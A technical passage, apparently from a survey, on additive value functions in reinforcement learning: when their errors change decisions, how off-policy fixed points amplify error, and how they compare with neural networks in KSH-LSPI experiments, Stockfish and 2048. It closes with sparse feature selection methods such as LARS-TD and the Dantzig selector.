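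In a factored decision process, the state consists of many variables, and each variable's next value depends directly on only a few of them. The optimal value function and policy may not share this structure. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011) credits Koller and Parr (1999) with this point, and *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs* (2012) repeats it. Both papers therefore approximate the optimal value function with a weighted sum of simple functions.

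### When a poor fit changes the decision

In the version with only working and idling, the large error in value is harmless. Both actions leave the robot's features unchanged, so they have the same future value, $0.5 \times 2s_1s_2 = s_1s_2$. It cancels in the comparison:

$$Q^*(s,\text{work}) - Q^*(s,\text{idle}) = s_1 + s_2 - 1.$$

The difference between the two actions' Q-values is exactly additive. If we fit an additive model to each action's Q-values over the same robots, both models make the same error. The errors cancel when we compare the actions, so the greedy policy is optimal.

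The errors may not cancel if the actions lead to different futures. Suppose a robot must first decide whether to buy a permit, which costs 0.2 and lets it choose between working and idling from the next step on. Without the permit, the robot retires and earns nothing. Buying is worth $s_1s_2 - 0.2$, and the best additive fit is $\tfrac12 s_1 + \tfrac12 s_2 - 0.45$.

| Robot | True value of buying | Additive fit | Right decision | Decision from the fit |
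|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | −0.20 | −0.45 | Retire | Retire |
| One part | −0.20 | +0.05 | Retire | Buy |
| Both parts | +0.80 | +0.55 | Buy | Buy |

Half of the robots have exactly one good part, and each of these loses 0.2 points because of the fit. The policy's average value therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even if the robots use the permit as well as possible afterwards.

An additive function could have led to the correct decision for every robot. For example, $s_1 + s_2 - 1.5$ is positive only for robots with both parts. Least squares doesn't find it because it minimises the squared error in value, not the number of wrong decisions.

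With the third action, no additive function would work, because buying would then be right when the features are equal and wrong when they differ. An additive score would need to be positive at (0,0) and (1,1) and negative at (0,1) and (1,0). But an additive function's scores at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its scores at (0,1) and (1,0), so one sum can't be positive while the other is negative.

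Even when the true difference between two actions is additive, the greedy policy can choose wrongly if the log leads the two models to be fitted over different states, because their errors then differ. Suppose the running cost is slightly higher, so that working earns $s_1 + s_2 - 1.1$. Only robots with two good parts should now work, and the true difference between the actions is still additive. Suppose also that in the log, robots with two good parts always worked, while the others worked or idled with equal probability. The model for idling has no records of robots with two good parts, so it fits the other three types perfectly with a value of zero. The model for working is fitted to all four types and can't match them all exactly. For a robot with one good part, it estimates a value of +0.16, although the true value is −0.1, so the greedy policy makes these robots work at a loss.

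Medical decisions often combine several treatments, and one can also write Q as a sum with one term per treatment, each depending on the whole state. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) gives conditions under which this sum introduces no bias. It also analyses settings that violate these conditions, where the sum reduces variance without making the policy worse.

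### How the fitting method can enlarge the error

The calculations so far used the best additive fit to the true values. LSPI and KSH-LSPI instead solve for the fixed point of the projected Bellman operator. The error of this fixed point has a simple bound when the data come from the policy under evaluation.

Let $\Pi Q^\pi$ be the closest function in the model class and $\hat Q$ the fixed point. Measure distance by the root mean squared difference over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. The error of $\hat Q$ has two parts at right angles to each other, so

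$$\lVert \hat Q - Q^\pi \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat Q - \Pi Q^\pi \rVert^2 + \lVert \Pi Q^\pi - Q^\pi \rVert^2.$$

Both $\hat Q$ and $\Pi Q^\pi$ come from applying the Bellman operator and then projecting, the first starting from $\hat Q$ and the second from $Q^\pi$. The operator shrinks distances by at least the factor $\gamma$ and the projection never increases them, so the first part is at most $\gamma^2\lVert \hat Q - Q^\pi \rVert^2$. Rearranging gives

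$$\lVert \hat Q - Q^\pi \rVert \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,\lVert \Pi Q^\pi - Q^\pi \rVert.$$

The factor is 1.15 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2020) attributes the bound to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. It shows that no method can improve the factor in the worst case if there are far fewer records than states, but that the factor can be much smaller in a particular problem. For the fleet of robots with permanent features, the fixed point for the optimal policy's state values equals the best additive fit, so the factor is 1.

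The proof uses the long-run distribution at one point. If states follow this distribution, they follow it one step later too, so averaging a function over next states cannot increase its mean square. In a log from another policy, a state that is rare in the data can be a very common next state. The fit then gives little weight to errors at that state, even though they enter many of the targets.

The two-position delivery robot shows how bad this can get. Its model has one coefficient, $w$, and assigns A the value $w$ and B the value $2w$. In a modified version of the task, the robot stays in B forever and earns 0.1 per step there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are still 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The following results assume unlimited data.

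| Share of records from A | Closest fit: A, B | Fixed point: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.51, 1.02 | 0.64, 1.29 |
| 30% | 0.54, 1.08 | 3.50, 7.00 |
| One third | 0.54, 1.09 | No solution |
| 40% | 0.56, 1.11 | −1.50, −3.00 |

In the long run, the robot is always in B, so the first row is the on-policy case. At 30%, the error of the fixed point is 25 times that of the closest fit, far above the on-policy limit of 2.3. Raising $w$ by 1 raises the value of A by 1 but its target by 1.8, so records from A move the estimate away from a solution. Records from B move it back, but the lower rows have too few of them. A spline with two coefficients would represent both positions exactly, but an additive model that lacks a needed interaction has the same limitation as this one-coefficient model.

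*The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) identifies two causes of unlimited amplification. Logged states may lead to states missing from the log, or the matrix $A$ in $A\beta = b$ may be close to singular, as in the example. More data doesn't help with either. The paper also shows that, under this weighted measure of error, the fixed point's worst-case factor is optimal up to a constant when these problems are severe, so switching to another estimator isn't a general solution.

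One alternative learns a separate value for each distinct combination of features, so it needs much more data and its result may not be additive. If every state appears in the log, its maximum error is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest maximum error in the model class. This factor is 4 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

KSH-LSPI can fall outside the on-policy case even when it evaluates the policy that produced the log, because its kernel weights favour records near one value of the candidate variable. This does no harm if the variable is a permanent trait, since the next record has the same value. If the variable changes between records, the weighted records no longer follow the policy's stationary distribution, and the bound doesn't apply.

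### Nearly additive problems

Exact additivity may be rare, but an additive approximation can be good enough if the features affect one another only weakly. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* gives the example of an administrator maintaining four computers connected in a ring. A failure can spread to a neighbour, so the features are not independent. But if each computer is unlikely to fail, a weighted sum with one on-off term per computer is enough for a close-to-optimal policy.

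*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) allows each term in the sum to depend on a small group of variables. In control problems, a sum of local terms can approximate the optimal value if the influence of one variable on another fades with the distance between them (Sperl, Saluzzi and colleagues, *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks*, 2025). However, each term covers a neighbourhood of variables. If a neighbourhood contains more than two, the sum would be accurate, but its terms could not all be drawn as curves and heatmaps.

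Chen and Peng measure how far a two-agent system is from separable. Their measure, $E$, is the smallest distance between its transition matrix and a separable one, where distance means the largest difference in the probability of any event. The error of the summed Q is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A + r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the largest absolute rewards of the two agents. If both are 1, the bound is $16E$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $720E$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The true Q cannot exceed 4 in the first case or 20 in the second. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is therefore no better than guessing zero everywhere unless $E$ is below about 0.03. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem cannot confirm it.

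In the same paper, Chen and Peng prove that the error of the summed Q grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents under an index policy, which gives each agent a score based on its own state and activates those with the highest scores. If the total value grows in proportion to the team, the relative error shrinks as agents are added. This supports summing over thousands of drivers, but not over nine features of one patient, which are few and not interchangeable.

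### What additivity gains from limited data

More records don't remove the error from missing interactions, because they only bring the estimate closer to the wrong function. But an additive model learns much faster. In the standard theory of ordinary regression, the best possible mean squared error falls like $n^{-2p/(2p+1)}$ if the true function is a sum of curves, one per feature, and like $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$ if it can be any smooth function of all the features. Here $n$ is the number of records, $d$ is the number of features, and $p$ is the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the true function has. With pairwise terms, the first rate becomes $n^{-2p/(2p+2)}$.

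With $p = 2$ and the nine features of the spine study, the rates are:

| Model | Exponent | Records needed to halve the error | Records needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 0.80 | 2.4 times as many | 18 times as many |
| Main effects and pairwise terms | 0.67 | 2.8 times as many | 32 times as many |
| Any smooth function | 0.31 | 9.5 times as many | 1,800 times as many |

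Adding pairwise terms costs little compared with dropping the additive form altogether.

As a rough calculation, suppose that with $n$ records the mean squared error is $n^{-0.31}$ for the unrestricted model and $B + n^{-0.80}$ for the additive one, where $B$ is the additive model's permanent error. The unrestricted model becomes more accurate at about 1,600 records if $B = 0.1$, and at about three million if $B = 0.01$. These thresholds ignore the constants in front of the rates, which differ between problems, so they illustrate only how sensitive the comparison is to $B$. The value of $B$ is unknown for the spine patients, whose log has 1,409 records.

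These rates hold when the regression targets are fixed. For off-policy evaluation, Zhao and colleagues prove that the error of their additive estimator depends on the number of features that matter and only on the logarithm of the total number of features. Going from ten features to 1,000 triples that logarithm. Their estimates also converge for a fixed number of patients if each patient's record becomes long enough. But they assume that the target policy's Q is additive and smooth. They also give sufficient conditions for Q to depend on only a few features, but those conditions don't make Q additive.

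Yang and Wang show that, when their transition condition holds, the number of samples needed to find a good policy is proportional to the number of functions $\phi_k$, however many states there are. Nine features with ten levels each have a billion combinations, but 90 indicator functions per action can represent every sum of main effects. The number of samples also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 8 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Yang and Wang assume a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and action, which a hospital doesn't have.

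### Can neural networks exploit additive structure?

The exponent of 0.31 for the unrestricted approach with nine features describes the hardest smooth functions, so a neural approximator may do better when the true Q is simple. A network that takes in all the features can represent a sum by using a separate group of units for each feature and adding their outputs, and the number of units grows in proportion to the number of features. This network has the same structure as a neural additive model, except that nothing forces the connections between the groups to be zero.

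*Separable approximations of optimal value functions under a decaying sensitivity assumption* (2023) relies on a more general form of this argument. Neural networks can avoid the exponential growth in size when the function they represent is built from simpler functions with few inputs. If a sum of local terms approximates the optimal value, a deep network can represent that sum efficiently. Sperl and colleagues extend the analysis of when such sums exist.

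A network that can represent a function may still need many records to learn it. A theorem from regression shows that when the true function is additive, the best-fitting network among deep networks of a suitable size, with limits on their connections, can reach nearly the additive rate, even if the network's design doesn't assume a sum. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not do, and that the targets are fixed, which they aren't in Q-learning.

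If those assumptions hold approximately, the real gap between the two approaches is much smaller than 0.80 versus 0.31 suggests. An additive model could still need fewer records, because it doesn't have to learn that the interactions are absent. But if Q contains strong interactions, a network can learn them as the log grows, which is impossible for a model without terms for them.

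## How do additive models perform against neural networks?

Only experiments can show whether an additive model or a neural network earns more reward from a given log, and the results described so far were mixed. Yang and colleagues' rule ensembles scored close to a DQN on most small tasks but failed on Taxi, and Siems and colleagues' additive inventory policy beat an ordinary network only in short runs. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues ran a more direct test, using an additive Q made of curves and heatmaps, but on a small simulated problem. Chess and the puzzle game 2048 provide evidence on a much larger scale, although the terms in those programs are far bigger than curves and heatmaps.

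### KSH-LSPI against four neural methods

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues compared KSH-LSPI with four ways of training a neural network. Neural fitted Q-iteration computes targets from the current network, trains the network to match them, and repeats. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network. Double DQN uses one copy to choose the best next action and the other to estimate its value, which reduces overestimation. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the log.

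All five methods learned from logs that a random policy produced in a simulated problem with two actions. The state had 5 or 50 features, and the number of episodes in the logs varied. KSH-LSPI ran at most three rounds of policy iteration. The researchers then ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes of ten steps and measured its regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best policy's.

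Three versions of KSH-LSPI used the first, second or third feature as the candidate variable. With the first feature, which was the most informative for the reward, the additive model had lower regret than the networks, and more episodes improved it further. With the second or third, it matched the networks at 100 episodes but did worse at 1,000.

These losses must come from estimation rather than from the additive form. If the true Q is a sum of one curve for $s_1$ and one for $s_2$, all three versions can represent it exactly. If Q also contains an interaction between $s_1$ and $s_2$, the version with $s_2$ as the candidate includes that pair, just as the winning version does. The winning version may do better because it estimates a separate constant for the effect of $s_1$ at each of 100 grid points, while the other two build that effect from five splines, which the group penalty pulls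 towards zero.

Each fit also had very little data. The bandwidth was 0.001, according to the appendix to an earlier version of the paper. If the training episodes had ten steps too, 100 episodes would give 1,000 records. With a Gaussian kernel and a candidate variable spread evenly from 0 to 1, each fit would then use the equivalent of 2.5 records to estimate 42 coefficients for five features, or 492 for fifty. Even 1,000 episodes would give each fit the equivalent of only 25 records, so the penalty must have determined much of the result.

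With 50 features, the additive model had more parameters than the neural networks. Its 100 fits had 49,200 coefficients in total. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so a network with 50 inputs and two outputs had about 7,600 weights.

The networks may have been undertrained. Each received 2,000 updates on batches of 256 records, and DQN and double DQN replaced the older copy of the network only every 500 updates. The appendix lists one set of learning rates and no search for better ones. The additive model's settings were also the same in every experiment, so neither it nor the networks were tuned for each log.

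### How demanding was the simulated problem?

The earlier version's appendix also gives the reward formulas. The printed components add up to

$$R(s,1) = 4s_1 + \sin(s_2^2), \qquad R(s,0) = 2s_3 - 5s_1^2 - 10.$$

The $s_3$ is probably a misprint for $s_2$, because according to the text only the first two features matter. Either way, action 1 earns at least two points more than action 0 in any state whose features lie between −3 and 3, which includes nearly all states. If every feature is 0.5, action 1 earns 2.2 and action 0 earns −10.3. Action 0 also reverses the signs of the features, and a negative $s_1$ lowers the reward for action 1 at the next step.

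If these formulas are right, always choosing action 1 is the best policy or very close to it. This policy ignores the state, and each feature's next value depends only on its current value, the action and random noise. The policy's Q is therefore exactly a sum of main effects, by the conditions in the previous section. Regret would then measure only whether a method had learned that one action is better everywhere. But Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues report clear differences between methods, so either the code used other formulas or several methods failed at an easy task.

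The transitions also make the problem easy. Only a tenth of each feature's value carries over to the next step, and the rest is new random variation, so the current features are of little use for predicting rewards two or three steps ahead. A method that estimated immediate rewards well and added a constant for each action's effect on the next state could do nearly as well as one that solved the Bellman equation. In the spine study, by contrast, a patient's age and recovery carry over from day to day.

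The random policy also tried both actions equally often in every kind of state. This suits KSH-LSPI, which has no protection against overestimating the value of rare actions, and removes the main advantage of conservative Q-learning. The actions in a hospital's log would be much less balanced.

The most serious limitation is the choice of candidate variable. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues wrote the reward function, so they knew which feature mattered most, and they acknowledge that performance depends heavily on this choice. Their published results therefore show only that an additive model can beat these networks if the analyst already knows the right candidate. An analyst with 50 features and a fixed log would have to fit up to 50 models and choose between them using held-out data. Because the Bellman loss can be misleading, this choice would require off-policy evaluation, which has its own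 errors. A fair comparison would include this selection step and report the regret of the chosen model.

### Stockfish's evaluation function

A chess program searches possible continuations and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Until 2020, the open-source program Stockfish estimated these values by adding terms that experts wrote by hand for features such as material, mobility, passed pawns and king safety. The program could print each term's contribution, so a user could see, for example, that White's advantage came mostly from an exposed black king.

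This sum was not a GAM in the contents of the 64 squares, because even a single term, such as king safety, could depend on many pieces around the king. The program also blended two sets of weights, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, according to how much material remained. A person could understand a term because it stood for a familiar chess concept, but no plot could show how it depended on the whole board.

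In August 2020 the developers added an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, which computes the value from basic inputs such as each piece's location. Its first layer adds up one contribution per piece. After most moves, the program only has to subtract the moved piece's old contribution and add the new one. The later layers combine these sums nonlinearly, so any group of pieces can interact.

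Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes two large tests in which the new version played the old one. The difference between two players' Elo ratings determines the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Time per game | Processor threads | Wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s plus 0.1 s per move | 1 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
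| 20 s plus 0.2 s per move | 8 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

Both gains correspond to a score of about 63%. Both versions had the same thinking time, so the gains already account for any loss from slower evaluation.

The gap later widened. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts the handcrafted evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network, which corresponds to a score of 81% for the network. Part of this gap exists because the developers kept improving the network for years after they stopped working on the handcrafted terms. The 2020 tests are a better measure because the handcrafted evaluation had been tuned extensively and recently at that point.

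Even in those tests, the two evaluations differed in how they were developed as well as in their form. Experts chose the old terms and tuned them by playing test games, whereas the network learned from millions of positions evaluated with moderately deep searches, so it could learn to anticipate some of what a search would find. A sum of learned terms, trained on the same positions, might have closed part of the gap. On the other hand, both versions used the same kind of search, which corrects many evaluation errors before they affect a move. The difference in accuracy on single positions may therefore be larger than the game results suggest.

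For a while, Stockfish used both a neural network and a sum of handcrafted terms. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived encyclopedia page, a change in August 2020 restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material and used the handcrafted terms elsewhere. This made the program up to 10% faster and gained another 20 Elo points. When one side is a rook ahead, a rough sum usually shows who is winning, and the time saved is worth more than the extra accuracy. The same could apply to a policy whose actions differ greatly in value in most states.

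The developers ended the hybrid in July 2023 by removing the handcrafted terms, which made up roughly a quarter of the code. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation that the old evaluation was probably the best of its kind but no longer mattered for the program's strength. According to the release notes, Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without the handcrafted terms. It also added a second, faster network for easily decided positions, the only job in which the sum of terms still had an advantage.

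### N-tuple networks for 2048

In the game 2048, the program learns the terms instead of relying on experts to write them. On each move, the player slides all the numbered tiles on a 4×4 board in one of four directions. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile of twice the value, and the player earns the new tile's value as a reward. The game then adds a 2 (with probability 0.9) or a 4 (with probability 0.1) in a random empty cell. The game ends when no move is possible.

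The action-value function has a convenient form here. A slide turns the board $s$ into a known board $s'$ before the random tile appears, so

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the expected sum of all later rewards, without discounting. A table of $V$ for every board would need about $10^{20}$ entries. An *n-tuple network* instead adds the results of several smaller tables:

$$V(s') = \sum_i T_i\big[\text{contents of the cells in group } i\big].$$

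Despite its name, an n-tuple network contains no neural network. Each table $T_i$ covers a fixed group of $n$ cells and has one entry for every combination of their contents. If a table covers the top row and the row contains 32, 2 and two empty cells, the program looks up the entry for that combination. After each move, it compares $V$ with the next reward plus the next value, and divides a small part of the difference equally among the entries it used. The program applies the same tables to all eight rotations and reflections of the board, so eight tables give 64 terms.

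The idea comes from optical character recognition. *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning, Multi-Stage Weight Promotion, Redundant Encoding* (2016) reports that Szubert and Jaśkowski were the first to apply it to 2048. Their best function had nearly 23 million parameters and averaged 100,178 points after a million training games.

In *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), Guei, Chen and Wu raised the scores much further with tables that each cover six cells. A cell has 16 possible contents, so each table has $16^6$ (16.8 million) entries. They trained each network on 100 million games and averaged the results of five training runs. The scores below are for play that looks only one move ahead.

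| Six-cell tables | Entries (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 261,433 |
| 5 | 84 | 279,653 |
| 6 | 101 | 337,951 |
| 7 | 117 | 360,286 |
| 8 | 134 | 370,907 |

Increasing the number of tables from four to eight raised the average by 42%. Different researchers designed the four-table and eight-table layouts, so better cell groups may account for some of the increase.

The fitting method also made a large difference. Earlier programs started with all entries at zero and often stuck to familiar positions. Guei and colleagues started with high values instead, so that unfamiliar positions looked attractive until the program had tried them. In the network with eight tables and the simplest learning rule, raising the initial value of a board from 0 to 160,000 increased the average score from 309,208 to 369,172. The share of games that reached a 32,768 tile rose from zero to 22%.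 The sum could represent the same functions in both cases, so the lower score came from too little exploration rather than a limit of the additive form. A comparison between an additive model and a neural network can be misleading for the same reason if either one explored too little during training.

They improved play further by using a second set of tables once the board contains a 16,384 tile. This resembles the candidate variable in KSH-LSPI, in that one property of the state determines which set of terms applies. The program also searched several moves ahead and, late in the game, reduced the tile values before evaluating a board, because boards with smaller tiles are more common in training. With these additions, it averaged 412,785 points looking one move ahead and 625,377 ± 40,936 looking six moves ahead. The previous best was 609,104 ± 38,433, a difference well within the margins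 of error, but the new program used only a fifth as many table entries.

The score of 625,377 is also the highest among the trained n-tuple networks that *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lists for comparison. In that study, AI agents wrote complete programs to play 2048 using at most one second of processor time per game. In the two conditions compared with these networks, the average scores fell between 99,916 (Szubert and Jaśkowski's network) and 174,000 (another small n-tuple network).

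These programs also show that an additive value function can work over long horizons. Merging doesn't change the total value of the tiles on the board, and each new tile adds 2.2 on average, so reaching a 32,768 tile takes nearly 15,000 moves, compared with ten steps in the KSH-LSPI test.

### Deep networks on the same game

Some published deep-learning scores for 2048 are far lower. *2048* (2025) tested DQN, PPO and two extensions of DQN, called QR-DQN and H-DQN. QR-DQN predicts a distribution of returns. H-DQN performed best of the four.

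| Method | Training games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 1,443 |
| PPO | 5,000 | 1,831 |
| QR-DQN | 5,000 | 3,479 |
| H-DQN | 5,000 | 5,694 |
| H-DQN | 9,000 | 6,536 |
| First n-tuple network | 1,000,000 | 100,178 |
| Eight six-cell tables | 100,000,000 | 370,907 |

Guei and colleagues used about 11,000 times as many training games as the longest H-DQN run, and H-DQN was still improving between 5,000 and 9,000 games. These scores therefore don't show that sums of tables are 50 times better than deep networks. They also don't show whether the best n-tuple network beats the best deep network, because stronger deep-learning players exist, including some that plan ahead.

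The table does illustrate a practical advantage of n-tuple networks, which is that they need little computation. The program with eight tables stores more than a hundred million numbers, but it evaluates a position by looking up and adding only 64 of them. Each update changes only the entries just used. This makes it feasible to train on 100 million games and to search several moves ahead during play. A deep network might learn more from each game, but it needs much more computation per position. Saving computation doesn't help a hospital with 1,409 records, because the number of records is the limit.

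### How much interaction can a term hold?

A model with only curves (one-cell terms) and heatmaps (two-cell terms) would be severely restricted in 2048. Equal tiles at the two ends of a row can merge in one slide only if both cells between them are empty, so a rule for this depends on all four cells. No sum of one-cell and two-cell terms can represent that rule exactly, but a single table covering the row can.

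A heatmap with 16 rows and 16 columns can show a table over two cells. A larger table needs one such heatmap for each combination of values in the remaining cells, so tables quickly become impossible to inspect as they grow.

| Cells per table | Entries | Heatmaps needed to show one table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 1 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 |

A patient person could look through the 120 heatmaps needed to show every pair of cells, but a single six-cell table would need more than 500 times as many. Guei and colleagues varied the number of tables but not the number of cells in each, so their results don't show how many points a model restricted to pairs would lose. The merging rule suggests a large loss, but measuring it would require training the pairwise model on the same games.

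One can still print the 64 terms for a board, or the differences between the terms for two moves, but these are hard to interpret because the tables overlap. The 64 terms cover a total of 384 cells on a board that has only 16, so each cell appears in 24 terms on average. The effect of a large tile in a corner can shift from one table to another without changing the value of any board, just as a heatmap can contain main effects. Entries that training never reached also keep their high initial values, which don't measure how good those positions are.

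As with a neural network, an analyst could decompose $V$ using functional ANOVA, plot the main effects and pairwise terms, and report how much of the variation in the differences in value between moves those terms explain.

Stockfish's old evaluation suggests another option, which is to build an interaction into a feature. The warehouse robot needed a heatmap because low charge is dangerous only when the charger is far away. If the designer instead gives the model a feature for how much charge the robot would have left when it reached the charger, a single curve can represent this danger, and it is as easy to understand as a curve for charge.

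This works only if someone knows in advance which combinations matter. Chess has centuries of recorded expertise, and Stockfish's developers could test new terms in thousands of games, yet a network trained on basic inputs still gained about 90 Elo points. According to an explanation reproduced on NextChessMove, the developers had kept the old terms partly because they might yield further inputs for the network, but they never did.

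## How many features can be dropped, and what does dropping them cost?

Experts chose the features in Stockfish's old evaluation. A hospital that records 100 measurements per patient may have no such guidance, so its analysts might start with all of them and let the fitting method discard some. The benefit depends on whether the method discards whole features, pairs of features or single coefficients.

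With eight splines per curve and two actions, main effects for 100 features take 1,600 coefficients, plus a constant for each action. Each pair of features adds 8 × 8 = 64 coefficients per action, so all 4,950 pairs add 633,600 in total.

| Model | Features to measure | Plots per action | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features, main effects only | 100 | 100 | 1,602 |
| 100 features, all pairs | 100 | 5,050 | 635,202 |
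| 10 features, all pairs | 10 | 55 | 5,922 |
| 100 features, one nonzero spline per curve | 100 | 100 | 202 |

The last model has the fewest coefficients, but it would still require nurses to record 100 measurements and readers to inspect 100 plots per action. Penalising coefficients one by one can produce such a model, whereas penalising all the coefficients of a curve together, as KSH-LSPI does, removes whole plots.

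### Sparse linear value functions

Research on this problem began with linear value functions. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which solves $A\beta = b$, overfits when it has to weight many functions using few records. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Regularization and Feature Selection in Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*, added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. In ordinary regression this penalty is called the Lasso, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. In LSTD, the weights $w$ must satisfy

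$$w = \arg\min_u\ \tfrac12\,\mathrm{mean}_i\big(\phi_i^Tu - r_i - \gamma\,\phi_i'^Tw\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k |u_k|.$$

Since $w$ also appears inside the target, no convex function has this solution as its minimum. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, LARS-TD, starts with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero. As it lowers the penalty, it adds a function once that function correlates with the remaining Bellman gap as strongly as those already in the model.

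*Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes an easier alternative, which applies the Lasso to the Bellman residual. This is an ordinary regression of the rewards on $\phi - \gamma\phi'$, but its solution differs from the fixed point. In the first delivery example, minimizing the residual gave a weight of 0.431, while the weight at the fixed point was 0.625.

The penalised fixed point, also known as Lasso-TD, can have several solutions. For the delivery robot that stays in position B, with 40% of the records from A, the average product of the feature and the Bellman gap is $0.12 + 0.08w$. At a solution, this average must equal $\lambda$ if $w$ is positive, $-\lambda$ if $w$ is negative, and anything from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ if $w$ is zero. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights 0, 1 and −4 are all solutions. A unique solution requires the matrix $A$ to be a P-matrix,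 which means that every submatrix with matching rows and columns has a positive determinant. Here $A$ is the single number −0.08, so it is not a P-matrix.

*A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* names this requirement as a drawback of Lasso-TD. The Dantzig selector minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, subject to no entry of $Aw - b$ exceeding $\lambda$ in absolute value. This is a linear programme for any $A$. In the example, its only solution at $\lambda = 0.2$ is $w = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it returns −0.25, although the closest fit to the true values is about 0.56, so an easier optimisation doesn't correct for a poor log.

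In these papers, a "feature" usually means a function of the state. *Regularized Off-Policy TD-Learning* (2020, first presented in 2012) tests feature selection on Mountain Car with 1,365 functions, though the task has only two measurements. If a model keeps 20 of those functions, every term can still depend on both measurements.

Selection also works poorly if every feature carries a little information. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) compressed 220 features into 16 mixtures and did 1.75 percentage points better than LARS-TD, which selected from the same 220. But the mixtures can draw on all 220 features, so compression doesn't reduce the number of features to measure or plot.

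Another drawback of the Lasso is that it shrinks large weights along with small ones. Penalties that level off for large weights reduce this shrinkage but are not convex. *Nonconvex Regularization for Feature Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies such a penalty to LSTD. *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* (2026) also moves beyond the Lasso, which it identifies as the focus of most earlier work.

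### When does Q depend on only a few features?

Zhao and colleagues combine the Dantzig selector with a GAM for Q and assume that most of its curves are zero. They give two conditions under which Q depends only on a small set of features, $K$:

- The reward and the probabilities of the entire next state depend only on the features in $K$ and the action. The policy can use any feature.
- The reward, the policy and the next values of the features in $K$ depend only on the features in $K$ and, except for the policy, on the action. The other features can change in any way.

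Suppose the warehouse robot also records the outdoor temperature, which does not affect its reward, its charge or its distance from the charger. If the policy ignores temperature, the second condition holds and temperature can be dropped from Q. If the policy recharges on cold days, today's temperature helps predict tomorrow's action, so it generally belongs in Q. The first condition would allow that policy only if today's temperature did not help predict tomorrow's. A list of relevant features therefore applies to one policy, just as the curves do.

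A feature that drops out of Q can still affect rewards or transitions. On a wet floor, a delivery might earn 0 or 2 points with equal probability instead of always earning 1. The expected reward is the same, so Q doesn't depend on wetness, although it would matter to anyone worried about bad outcomes. Effects can also cancel over time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a feature that adds 0.9 points now and subtracts 1 point at the next step leaves Q unchanged.

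### The group Dantzig estimator

For each record, let $\delta_i$ be the gap between the Bellman target and the model's value. At the true Q, this gap averages zero in every state, so it should be uncorrelated with every spline. With $N$ records, the estimator solves

$$\min\ \sum_{a,j} \lVert\beta_{j;a}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big\lVert \frac1N \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} \varphi_j(s_{i})\,\delta_i \Big\rVert \le \lambda \ \text{ for every } j \text{ and } a,$$

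where $\varphi_j(s_i)$ lists the splines of feature $j$ at record $i$. A similar constraint applies to the constants, with the tolerance $\lambda$ divided by the square root of the number of splines. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it, whereas KSH-LSPI's coordinate updates have no such guarantee. The constants carry no penalty, which avoids much of KSH-LSPI's bias towards zero. Analysts can also exempt features they want to keep.

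The theory requires the log to cover the relevant directions. Let $e$ be any error in the coefficients that falls mainly on the relevant features, $\xi$ the splines for a logged state and action, and $u$ the expected splines one step later under the target policy. For some constant $c > 0$, the condition is

$$E\big[(e^T\xi)^2 - \gamma^2 (e^Tu)^2\big] \ge c\,\lVert e\rVert^2.$$

The condition requires an error to change the values of logged states by more than it changes the discounted values of the states that follow. In the delivery example with one coefficient, the left side for $e = 1$ is $0.76 - 3p$, where $p$ is the share of records from A. It is 0.46 at $p = 0.1$, where the fixed point was reasonable, and −0.14 at $p = 0.3$, where the estimates were 3.5 and 7. Zhao and colleagues note that the condition can fail if the logged policy rarely takes a relevant action or if features are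 nearly collinear, and that longer trajectories don't help if the long-run behaviour lacks coverage.

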